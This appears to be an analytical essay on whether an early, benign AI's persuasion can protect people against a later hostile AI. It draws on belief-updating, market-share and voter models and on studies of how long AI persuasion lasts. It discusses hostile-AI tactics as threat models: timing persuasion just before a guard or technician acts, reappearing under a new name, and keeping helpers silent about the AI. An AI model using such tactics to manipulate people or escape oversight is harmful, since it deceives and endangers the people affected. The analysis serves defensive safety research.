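A Bayesian listener gives each message a weight that depends on how unsure she already is and how reliable she takes the message to be. Suppose she wants to know how often an AI system gives bad advice. Let *P* be the variance of her estimate, which measures her uncertainty, and let *r* be the variance of the noise in a message, which measures how far messages tend to stray from the truth. Each message moves her by this fraction of the gap between her estimate and what the message claims:

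*k* = *P* / (*P* + *r*)

Afterwards she is surer than before, and her variance falls from *P* to *Pr* / (*P* + *r*).

Suppose the truth never changes and her starting belief counts for as much as one message, so that *P* = *r*. The first message moves her halfway, the second a third of the way and the third a quarter. After 99 messages, *P* is down to *r*/100, and the hundredth moves her by only 1/101 of the gap.

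In this model, the listener's belief at any point is the average of everything she has heard, with her starting belief counted as one more item, so the order of the messages doesn't matter. After a hundred messages from a benign AI, a newcomer's first message would barely change her belief, and the newcomer would need 101 to pull her halfway to its own claim. The benign AI's advantage comes from having sent more messages rather than from going first, and a chatbot could send 101 in an afternoon.

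A careful listener would also discount repetition, because a source that is wrong once may be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose all the messages from one source share an error whose variance equals that of her starting belief. Then even endless messages from the benign AI can only halve the variance of her belief. An equally credible newcomer that sends messages for just as long will move her a third of the way from her current belief to its claim. Under these assumptions, years of extra messages from the benign AI would make no difference.

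People may become set in their views faster than a Bayesian would. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) argues that models of opinion should let people grow more stubborn with time. Whether this preserves an early lead depends on how fast *k* falls. If it falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, enough contrary messages will erase any gap. If it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original gap survives no matter how many messages follow.

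### When the truth moves

Many of the facts that matter here do change. An AI system that was safe last month may not be safe after an update, and a listener who knows this becomes a little less sure between one message and the next. Let *q* be the variance that this drift adds each time. Her uncertainty stops shrinking when the amount she loses by hearing a message equals the amount she gains from drift:

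*P* = *Pr* / (*P* + *r*) + *q*

Multiplying both sides by *P* + *r* and cancelling *Pr* gives:

*P*<sup>2</sup> − *qP* − *qr* = 0

With a drift variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the positive solution is *P* ≈ 0.37. The weight on a new message therefore settles at 0.37/1.37, or about 0.27, and is the same after a hundred messages as after ten thousand. Three contrary messages will remove more than half the gap, and ten will leave about 4% of it.

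The first persuader's influence lasts longer when drift is slower. If *q* is 0.001, the weight on each new message settles near 0.03, and a newcomer needs about 22 messages to close half the gap. So a benign AI's early lessons should last longer on matters that hardly change, such as how fraud works, than on matters that change often, such as which systems are currently safe.

The noise term allows a different sort of protection. If she believes that a source's messages have nothing to do with the truth, *r* is infinite for that source and *k* is zero. Even *r* = 100 cuts *k* from 0.27 to about 0.004. But *r* is specific to each source, so she will still give a weight of 0.27 to the next one she considers ordinary. An early persuader can therefore get her to ignore a source, but the same message could still sway her if it came from another one, so a hostile system could return under a new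 name or borrow a trusted one.

### Shares that follow present effort

The Lanchester model, which marketing scholars adapted from a model of combat, has no evidence in it at all. Two firms compete for a fixed group of customers, and each steadily takes some of the other's. *Mean Field Model for an Advertising Competition in a Duopoly* (2022) describes it as a competitive extension of a 1957 advertising model by Vidale and Wolfe. Let *x* be the incumbent's share, *a* the rate at which it wins over the newcomer's people, and *b* the rate at which the newcomer wins over the incumbent's:

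d*x*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *x*) − *bx*

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, at *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). This resting share doesn't depend on the starting share, whose effect fades over time because the distance from the resting share shrinks in proportion to *e*<sup>−(*a* + *b*)*t*</sup>.

Suppose an incumbent has the whole audience when a newcomer arrives, and both persuade at a rate of 0.5 a year. The incumbent has about 68% of the audience after one year, 57% after two and 50% in the long run. If it had stopped persuading when the newcomer arrived, it would have had 61% after one year, 37% after two and eventually nobody. If both persuaded at a rate of 0.05 a year instead, the incumbent would still have 95% after one year, so a lead can last a long time when persuasion is slow.

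Large shares are especially hard to keep. An incumbent with 90% of the people has only the other 10% left to win, while the newcomer can draw from the 90%. Holding steady at 90% requires a persuasion rate nine times the newcomer's, and holding steady at 99% requires a rate ninety-nine times the newcomer's.

If persuasion rates were proportional to spending, this would match Christiano's story, in which 99% of the resources secure 99% of the influence. But extra persuasion may get more expensive. In a numerical example in *On Discrete-Time Approximations to Infinite Horizon Differential Games* (2021), cost is proportional to effort raised to the power 1.5, so nine times the effort costs 27 times as much. With those costs, a newcomer with 1% of the money would end up with about 4.5% of the people. The exponent was chosen for illustration, not measured, but any exponent above 1 would give the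 smaller side a larger share of the people than of the money.

Word of mouth, by contrast, makes a lead easier to keep, because customers recommend what they use. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (2022) used data on Coke and Pepsi from 1968 to 1986 to estimate what each firm believed about advertising. It assumed that Coke's beliefs followed the Lanchester equation and that Pepsi's followed a 1989 variant by Sorger, which allows for word of mouth. Sorger's equation replaces the two shares in Lanchester's with their square roots, and its resting share is *a*<sup>2</sup>/(*a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>). An incumbent could then keep 90% with only three times the newcomer's effort, but the resting share still doesn't depend on the starting share.

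### Conversions that are final

Network models follow individual people, and some favour the first persuader. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos asked which few people a company should win over first to spread a product as far as possible. In one of their models, each new convert gets a single chance to convert each neighbour. In another, a person adopts the product once a large enough share of her neighbours, weighted by their influence on her, have done so. In the main version of both models, people who adopt the product never give it up.

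*Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Bharathi, Kempe and Salek, 2007) studies rival products. A small example shows how a head start helps when conversion is permanent. Ten people stand in a row, and each convert persuades the next person along after a week. A benign AI converts the person at the left end. Four weeks later, when it has five people, a hostile AI converts the person at the right end. When the two sides meet, the benign AI has seven people and the hostile one has three, and nobody switches after that. If the hostile AI had arrived after nine weeks, everyone would already have been converted.

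The latecomer can do better if it knows where the incumbent began. *Algorithmic Design for Competitive Influence Maximization Problems* (2014) notes that most work on such competition takes "the follower's perspective", in which one player picks its targets after seeing the other's. In the row of ten, a follower would start with the sixth person, block the benign AI's path and get five people instead of three, but it still couldn't win over any of the first five.

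Kempe and colleagues consider a variant, the "Only-Listen-Once" model, that is close to a pure case of pre-emption. The first neighbour who tries to persuade someone has some chance of success, and every later attempt fails. They wrote the model for a single product. If it also held across rivals, a benign AI could protect a person just by speaking to her first, even if she didn't believe what it said. In a milder variant, each failed attempt can reduce the chance that the next will succeed.

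Some formal models let people switch back. Each person reconsiders at every step, and the models measure success by the total time people spend converted. A persuader with a limited number of interventions may do better to spread them out than to use them all at the start.

Which version applies depends on what people are doing. *Revisiting Non-Progressive Influence Models* (2014) gives retweeting news as an example of a permanent step, and choosing a mobile phone company as a reversible one. It found that the best people to target in one case are not necessarily the best in the other. Trust seems much more like choosing a phone company, but a hostile AI may want things from people that are more like the retweet. The employee at Arup could stop believing in the video call the next day, but had already made the transfers. Permanence can therefore help a latecomer too, because changing someone's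 mind briefly can be enough to get them to do something that nobody can undo.

### People who keep changing their minds

In the voter model, which dates from the 1970s, an early lead improves the first persuader's odds of keeping the audience but does not guarantee it. In this model, each person occasionally picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's opinion. Suppose ten people can all meet one another and seven of them side with the benign AI. When two people disagree, each is equally likely to copy the other, so the benign AI's expected share stays at 70%. But random copying eventually leads the whole group to agree, and there is a 30% chance that they all side with the hostile AI.

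Even these odds disappear once some members, called stubborn agents or zealots, never change their minds. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), Acemoglu, Como and colleagues suggest that they might represent leaders, political parties or media sources. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) notes that one zealot with no opposing zealot eventually converts the entire population, whatever it believed at the start.

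With zealots on both sides, opinion keeps fluctuating around an average that depends only on how many there are of each. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) gives a formula for the difference between the two sides' shares. Rewritten for the share of one side, with *Z*<sub>1</sub> zealots against *Z*<sub>2</sub>, it is:

*Z*<sub>1</sub> / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub>)

Thirty zealots for the benign AI and ten for the hostile one give the benign AI 75% support on average, whether in a town or a whole country. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026) proves that when everyone can meet everyone, there is only one possible set of long-run probabilities for the splits, so the starting split can't affect them. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), once zealotry passes a critical level, most persuadable people side with the larger group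 of zealots.

The formula has the same shape as the Lanchester resting share. When ordinary people copy one another, gains and losses cancel on average, so only copying zealots changes the average share. In a population of *N*, that share follows the Lanchester equation with *a* = *Z*<sub>1</sub>/*N* and *b* = *Z*<sub>2</sub>/*N* for each round of copying.

Population size does affect how long this takes. If a million people each copy someone once a day, and forty of them are zealots, the gap between the present share and the resting share shrinks by 63% every 25,000 days. That is about 68 years, so an early lead would last most of a lifetime. With 40,000 zealots, the same change takes 25 days. A program that repeats one message to everyone it reaches fits the definition of a zealot, and running more copies of it may cost very little, so a benign AI's supporters shouldn't count on the slow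 case.

They could add zealots too, human or otherwise. In 2013, Yildiz and co-authors studied where in a network zealots have the most effect. The contest depends on how many zealots each side has now and where they are, so having placed them years ago helps only if they are still there and still zealous.

### The price of leaving

Economists who study switching costs start with the customer. Farrell and Klemperer's 2006 survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, which draws on Klemperer's 1995 paper, traces these costs to investments a customer would have to repeat for a new seller, such as buying equipment or learning a product. The costs can also be psychological, since people come to prefer what they have already chosen.

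A simple model of switching costs has two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Serving her costs either firm 10 per period, and changing firms would cost her 3. In the second period, the firm that already has her can charge just under 13, because its rival won't go below 10 and she would lose 3 by moving. Both firms foresee this and compete for her at the start, which pushes the first price down to 7. She pays 20 in total, the same as she would without a switching cost.

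The incumbent's protection is worth exactly 3. It holds because the rival won't sell at a loss in the last period, when no later profit could make up for it. As with Dixit's newcomer, that reason doesn't apply to a hostile system. If the system wants a technician's access codes, it could charge her nothing, or pay her. Whether a switching cost keeps the system out depends on how much it values her cooperation.

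Real switching costs can be large. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1999 study by Shum, who found that American households behaved as if switching breakfast cereal brands cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands. Shum also found that advertising could draw away customers loyal to a rival. Farrell and Klemperer point out that such studies assume buyers never consider the future, so the amounts are rough.

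Some of these barriers to switching also have to be overcome only once. Someone who has learned to use two programs can move between them freely, whereas someone who rents equipment pays again each time she returns it and rents elsewhere. If most of the effort of changing AI assistants is learning to use the new one, then that barrier no longer holds back a person who has tried a newcomer once. It doesn't stop her from switching back either, so the newcomer can't rely on it to keep her.

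Switching costs hinder large-scale entry more than small-scale entry. An incumbent that has to charge everyone the same price and has many loyal customers tends to keep that price high, so a newcomer can undercut it among people who have no supplier yet. For this reason, large market shares tend to shrink, and small-scale entry is often easy. Winning over many of the incumbent's existing customers is much harder, and the incumbent can sometimes pre-empt large-scale entry by cutting its price early to lock in more customers before the newcomer arrives.

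A benign AI that didn't exploit its loyal users might leave rivals little room to undercut it, but it would still have to win each new generation of users. A hostile system that needed only a few well-placed people could enter on a small scale, so the difficulty of entering on a large scale would not protect those people much.

Network effects, which make a product such as a telephone network worth more to each user because others use it, can protect an incumbent far more strongly. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that such markets are unstable at first and later lock in, after which entry is often nearly impossible. If people came to make all their contracts through one benign AI because everyone else did, a rival service might never get started. But network effects do much more to keep people using a service than to keep their beliefs from changing. For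 example, a woman who can't leave her friends' messaging network can still take advice from a stranger on it.

### When pre-emption of belief would succeed

An early lead lasts in these models if people can't switch back, if the world doesn't change, or if switching costs more than a newcomer will pay to offset. The second condition is the weakest, because in an unchanging world a newcomer needs longer to persuade people, but the lead is permanent only if people very quickly become harder to persuade or if there is a limit on how much the newcomer can say.

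Some beliefs nearly meet these conditions. "Strangers who ask for passwords are usually thieves" has been true for decades, and people can check it against the news. Someone who has built a career or a circle of friends around a conviction would lose a lot by giving it up. But a newcomer only has to convince this person that it isn't hostile itself, and she can change her mind about that in a moment without visibly losing anything.

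Where none of the conditions holds, the benign side can still keep most people by continuing to persuade them. Keeping 99% of people in the long run may be enough for an election. It is much less reassuring for the 200 guards, any one of whom could release something important alone, because on average two of them would be on the wrong side.

### Where the models are too simple

In the Lanchester and voter models, true and false messages work equally well. This may make the newcomer look too strong if honest claims are easier to defend. The models also usually hold each side's persuasive power constant, which can make the newcomer look too weak, because a hostile AI that arrives later may be more capable. If *b* doubles from 0.5 to 1 while *a* stays at 0.5, the incumbent's resting share falls from 50% to 33%.

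The Lanchester and voter models also lack memory. A person who returns to the benign AI after a hostile one cheated her counts the same as someone who never left, although the experience has probably changed how she treats the next stranger. The worked examples leave out decay.

Differences between people may matter more. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with people and asked them how much they agreed after each of its messages. When they grouped 84 of the resulting records, 44 people had barely moved, by 0.04 on average on a normalised scale, while the other 40 had moved by 0.44. Those 40 shifted sharply at first, then drifted partly back before the conversation ended. A Bayesian listener who hears only messages from one side, all making the same claim, would never drift back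 in this way.

Averages are misleading if some people hardly move. Suppose half of an incumbent's audience never switches and the two sides persuade the other half equally well. The incumbent then ends up with 75% of the people instead of 50%, a permanent gain from arriving first. But each participant discussed only one claim in a single short conversation, so the 44 who held firm might have changed their minds on another subject or with a persuader who had more time.

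Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener whose beliefs support one another, so that a change in one spreads to the rest. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving this listener 81 out of 100, real participants 80, and simulated listeners without such updating about 64. A language model's rating is weak evidence about human minds. But if people's beliefs do support one another in this way, a newcomer can weaken a well-defended belief by challenging the undefended ones that support it, which none of the simpler models above allows for.

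## How long does a change of mind last?

In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, some people who argued with GPT-5 had moved partly back toward their original views before the conversation ended. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project that followed people for months. It ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, most of whom faced an AI or a human trying to persuade them.

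In the first three of its four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The effect is how much further they moved than people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All of the groups did worse than AI:

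| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The eight hours of coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were. Older models had no such lead over people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders.

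In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone to rate the proposals again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments responded. By then five to ten months had passed, usually ten. In the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

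About 14% of AI's effect therefore remained, compared with about 5% of the human effect. This is only weak evidence that a larger share of AI's persuasion lasts, because the remaining human effect could plausibly be as high as 1.9 points, a quarter of the original. The researchers also hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, though they had registered the main experiments.

An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it. The difference would hardly matter to a campaign that needs a majority. But if a hostile AI spoke once to each of the 200 guards, about 28 of them would keep the full change in the second case.

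In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1, and neither effect was detectable. But the charity still had the first donations, which, like the transfers at Arup, didn't depend on anyone staying persuaded.

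### Many claims, true or not

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

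Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern earlier in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the models to argue from facts made them more persuasive but less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others.

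When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of saying a lot than a cause of persuasion. A hostile system therefore gains little from lying, though lying doesn't hurt it much either, at least within a single conversation.

Researchers on the same project trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Models the size of Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, so guarding data centres would not prevent people from using persuaders like this one.

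The ten-month results show no sign that AI's effects on opinion faded sooner than the human ones. A faster decline was plausible because psychologists have long expected opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny to fade faster, and AI's long, rapid messages leave little time for scrutiny.

### Why one half-life doesn't fit

A half-life is the time in which half of whatever remains disappears. If an effect has a constant half-life *h*, the share left after time *t* is:

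2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another, which implies a half-life of about three weeks. At that rate, less than 0.02% of the effect would survive ten months, so 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002, whereas the measured figure was 1.9.

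A constant half-life calculated from the ten-month result also fails to match the one-month result. If 14% of the effect remains after ten months, the half-life is about three and a half months, and 82% should have remained after one month. That is about twice what the 2025 project found. Even if every re-survey had come after only five months and the true remaining effect was 0.4 points, the bottom of the plausible range, a constant half-life would leave 50% after one month, which is still more than the project found.

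Decay that starts fast and then slows would fit both figures. For example, if 14% of the effect never faded and the rest had a half-life of 17 days, 39% would remain after one month and 14% after ten. Both figures would also fit if the remaining share fell by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in time, from 39% at one month to 14% at ten and 5% at a hundred. Only the first curve leaves a permanent effect, and two figures aren't enough to tell which curve is closer to the truth.

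The comparison is also between two projects that differed in their models, instructions and issues, and in which participants answered the follow-up. The change of mind could have had a different constant half-life in each project. Given these figures, though, the one-month result can't be used to predict how much of the change will be left a year later, or the reverse.

### Beliefs that stayed changed

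The best-known example of a lasting change of mind involves conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the first of two main experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who had discussed a neutral topic.

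Two months later, the researchers found no significant change in belief since just after the conversation. The result is fairly precise, with a statistical range that allows for a relapse of only about 2 points. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old belief, an effect of 12.7 points would remain.

*Science*, which published the paper behind those figures, later issued an editorial expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they released corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction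 Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Perhaps these changes lasted, when shifts in policy opinions faded within a month, because the AI removed a reason the believer had personally relied on. Someone who learns that a famous photograph is a fake doesn't easily forget it, and may never hear anyone defend the photograph again. But people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week, and these tend to push their opinions back towards where they started. If that guess is right, the changes last only if nobody argues the other side, and a hostile AI would argue it.

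The benefit may extend to later events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports on a similar experiment that followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. After a second attempt two months later, people who had discussed the first one with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would be concealed. A follow-up after the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk was less conclusive.

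Several experiments have looked for decay after two weeks, which is rather early to find it:

- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty people judged moral cases before and after talking with a persuasive chatbot, and the shift was still present two weeks later.
- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a chatbot that favoured duties with one that favoured good consequences. The first one's effect faded partly in two weeks, and the second one's showed no detectable change.
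- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found an identical gain of 0.187 points immediately and after 14 days, though in humility about one's own knowledge, not in an opinion.

Failing to detect decay doesn't show there was none. In the humility experiment, the statistical range allows a loss of almost half the gain. The curve with the 17-day half-life implies a loss of just over a third in two weeks, so even this result, from the largest of the three groups, is compatible with it.

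### What campaigns find

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and researchers paid them to read. Political campaigns have to reach people who would rather be doing something else, and they usually have a smaller effect.

Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised the order in which a governor's re-election campaign spent about $2 million on advertising. Daily telephone polls showed that the television advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect faded within a couple of weeks. If a campaign had spent its whole budget in the summer, little of the effect would have remained by November.

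*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that advertising and personal contact have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Early contact sometimes changed people's choice when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had decayed by election day. Voters in these elections already have a party and hear from both sides, so this is the closest everyday parallel to a hostile AI that arrives late and faces an active opponent.

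The parallel is imperfect because most campaign contact is brief and can't answer each voter's objections at length as a chatbot can. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But they acknowledge that 15 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey.

Some doorstep conversations do have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers talked with voters in South Florida for about ten minutes each. They encouraged voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider transgender people's experience in that light. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later.

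When Hackenburg and colleagues told language models to use this style of canvassing, the models were less persuasive than when told simply to be as persuasive as they could. The two findings concern different subjects and settings, and an AI may just be bad at the technique. Still, they suggest that the approach with the largest immediate effect may not be the one that lasts.

### Who has to come back

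Because changes of mind decay, a persuader has to repeat the message to maintain them. We can add decay to the updating rule, with persuadability *k* = 0.3, by assuming that 39% of any shift survives each month while the rest slips back towards the person's original opinion. One message moves her 30% of the way to the persuader's view. A month later she is only 12% of the way there, and a second message takes her to 38%. If the messages continue monthly, she eventually alternates between 41% just after each message and 16% just before the next.

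More frequent visits are far more effective. At the same rate of decay, a weekly visitor keeps her between 55% and 69% of the way, and a daily visitor keeps her above 90%. An assistant she consults every day therefore has a large advantage over a stranger who reaches her once a month, but only while she keeps consulting it. If the assistant disappears, its influence decays at the same rate as the stranger's.

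This weakens the case for persuading people once, early, and then relying on the result. It also limits a hostile AI that needs lasting support, such as voters who will back a permissive law next year or helpers who will keep quiet about the AI. A hostile AI also has to return to people, and each return risks exposure, whereas a benign AI has no reason to hide its visits. If each contact has a 5% chance of being reported, twenty contacts have a 64% chance of producing at least one report.

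A hostile system that needs only one action has a large advantage, because it can speak to a technician an hour before it needs her password, when none of its effect has faded. The benign AI can't predict when that will be. If it warns her once a month, an attacker can act the day before the next warning, when only 39% of the last one's effect remains. Training people to resist can fade in the same way, and a second conversation may undo the first before its effect would have faded on its own.

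These calculations assume that a tenth conversation works as well as the first. It might work less well because the person has already heard the arguments, or better because she has come to like the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a topic for future research, and the closest studies cover weeks, not months.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same AI in four weekly sessions. After each session, they reported how much it had changed their opinion, which is weaker evidence than ratings taken before and after. Another 1,874 people registered but didn't complete the study or failed its quality checks, so those who remained were probably unusually willing to keep talking.

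People may come to like an AI more or less as they keep using it. Over successive sessions in *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot, rated it as more competent and told it more about themselves. But the month-long study *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship became less appealing with exposure. Neither result shows whether people's beliefs changed along with their feelings.

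*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a study in which people had help from an honest AI system over four weeks. They judged news items more accurately while they had its help, but when they judged new items alone later in the same session, they did steadily worse from week to week. Repeated help from an AI might therefore make people more dependent on it.

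The persuaders in the ten-month follow-up were also strangers who spoke about a given policy only once in that experiment. An assistant that someone has trusted for years could have a much longer-lasting effect. To test this, researchers would need to have a familiar assistant argue for something over many months, then stop, and measure how much of the effect remained a year later.

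## Can a later persuader undo an earlier one, and does the truth help?

The opinions in the ten-month follow-up slipped back without anyone arguing against them. Counterarguments can change minds back much faster. A hostile AI can argue people out of what a benign one taught them, and the benign AI can then try to win them back. Which one prevails may depend on who speaks last and on whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones.

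### A false belief and its correction

The researchers who used GPT-4 Turbo to weaken conspiracy beliefs have since tested whether AI can strengthen them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026; first released in January and since revised) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

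The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse a request. After about five minutes of conversation, people who heard the case for their theory believed it 13.6 points more on average, and people who heard the case against it believed it 12.1 points less. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance.

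The misled participants then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked with a standard GPT-4o that rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o was also the persuader. Belief rose by 11.9 points, and the correction then lowered it by 15.4.

These figures give a rough check on whether the first persuader made people harder to persuade again. Participants in the first experiment started at about 55, so the misleading AI moved them about 30% of the way to full belief (*k* = 0.30 in the updating rule). The correction then moved them about 28% of the way to full disbelief (*k* = 0.28). People who heard only the case against moved 22% of the way to full disbelief, so those who had just changed their minds were, if anything, easier to persuade.

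The false claims may have kept some influence after they were corrected, even though people ended up below their starting point. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below where they began, while those who were misled and then corrected finished only 5.8 points below. By that comparison, the first persuader kept about 6 points of influence, and almost 10 in the second experiment. Some of this gap may exist because the correction addressed particular false claims, while the AI that argued against the theory attacked all of it.

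The conditions also favoured the correction. It came within minutes, before anyone could act on the new belief or repeat it to friends. Participants knew they had probably been misled, and the first AI had no chance to reply. The correcting AI had a full transcript, including the first AI's instructions. In practice, a benign AI would rarely have access to someone's conversation with a hostile one, or evidence that it had taken place. The participants had started out undecided, so the results may not apply to committed believers. They also gave their last rating straight after the correction, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

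Years of using AI might change persuadability in a way that one conversation doesn't. When Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. A benign AI that served people well for years would probably increase both their trust and their use, which could have opposite effects on how persuadable they are. The researchers didn't assign anyone to trust AI or to use it often, so other differences between people could explain both patterns.

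### Who speaks last

A primacy effect occurs when the first of two opposing messages has more influence, and a recency effect occurs when the second does. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested how timing affects which one occurs. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* reports that they used an edited court transcript from a damages claim over a defective vaporizer, with the plaintiff's side in one block and the defendant's in another. Participants received the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their judgement either immediately or a week later.

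One explanation of the results combines a small, constant advantage for the first message with forgetting that is fast at first and then slows. Suppose that a message keeps 80% of its force after an hour, 30% after a week and 25% after two weeks, and that coming first multiplies its force by 1.2. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Miller and Campbell found:

| Gap between messages | Time of judgement | Force of first message | Force of second message | Actual result |
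|---|---|---|---|---|
| About an hour | At once | 0.96 | 1.00 | No clear advantage |
| About an hour | A week later | 0.36 | 0.30 | Primacy |
| A week | At once | 0.36 | 1.00 | Recency |
| A week | A week later | 0.30 | 0.30 | No clear advantage |

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and memory did not account for the changes in opinion.

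The hostile AI has its best opportunity in the third row, because there it can speak just before the person acts. A compulsory delay between hearing a request and granting it would move the person to the fourth row, where speaking last no longer helps. The benign AI benefits from speaking first only in the second row, where the hostile AI has to speak almost immediately afterwards and then wait a week for the decision.

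In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing political messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

But some people kept their first view. They evaluated each message as it arrived, so they already had an opinion when the next one came. Others waited until someone asked for their opinion, then formed one from what they remembered, which was mostly the latest message. Chong and Druckman could produce either habit. In an experiment about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, they asked some participants how much each message raised or lowered their support for the law, and asked others only how dynamic the message's language was.

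This is better evidence for pre-emption than anything in the conspiracy experiments, because early contact did make some people harder to move. It suggests that a benign AI should ask people to reach their own judgement about a danger instead of just telling them about it. But if a hostile AI used the same method first, the people who accepted its message would be harder to win back.

Deciding whether to trust an AI may be more like judging a person than judging a lawsuit. According to LibreTexts, primacy is much stronger when people judge each other, although a first impression counts for less after thirty years of marriage. A benign AI that arrives early therefore has a good chance of making a favourable impression that lasts for some time, but an AI that arrives later still makes its own first impression.

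The last speaker can also answer its opponent without being answered, an advantage that doesn't depend on memory. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), language models debated 145 moral and other contentious questions, and the judge, also a language model, showed a significant bias towards the model that spoke second in each round. This is weak evidence about people, but a human listener is in the same position if the conversation ends before the first speaker can reply.

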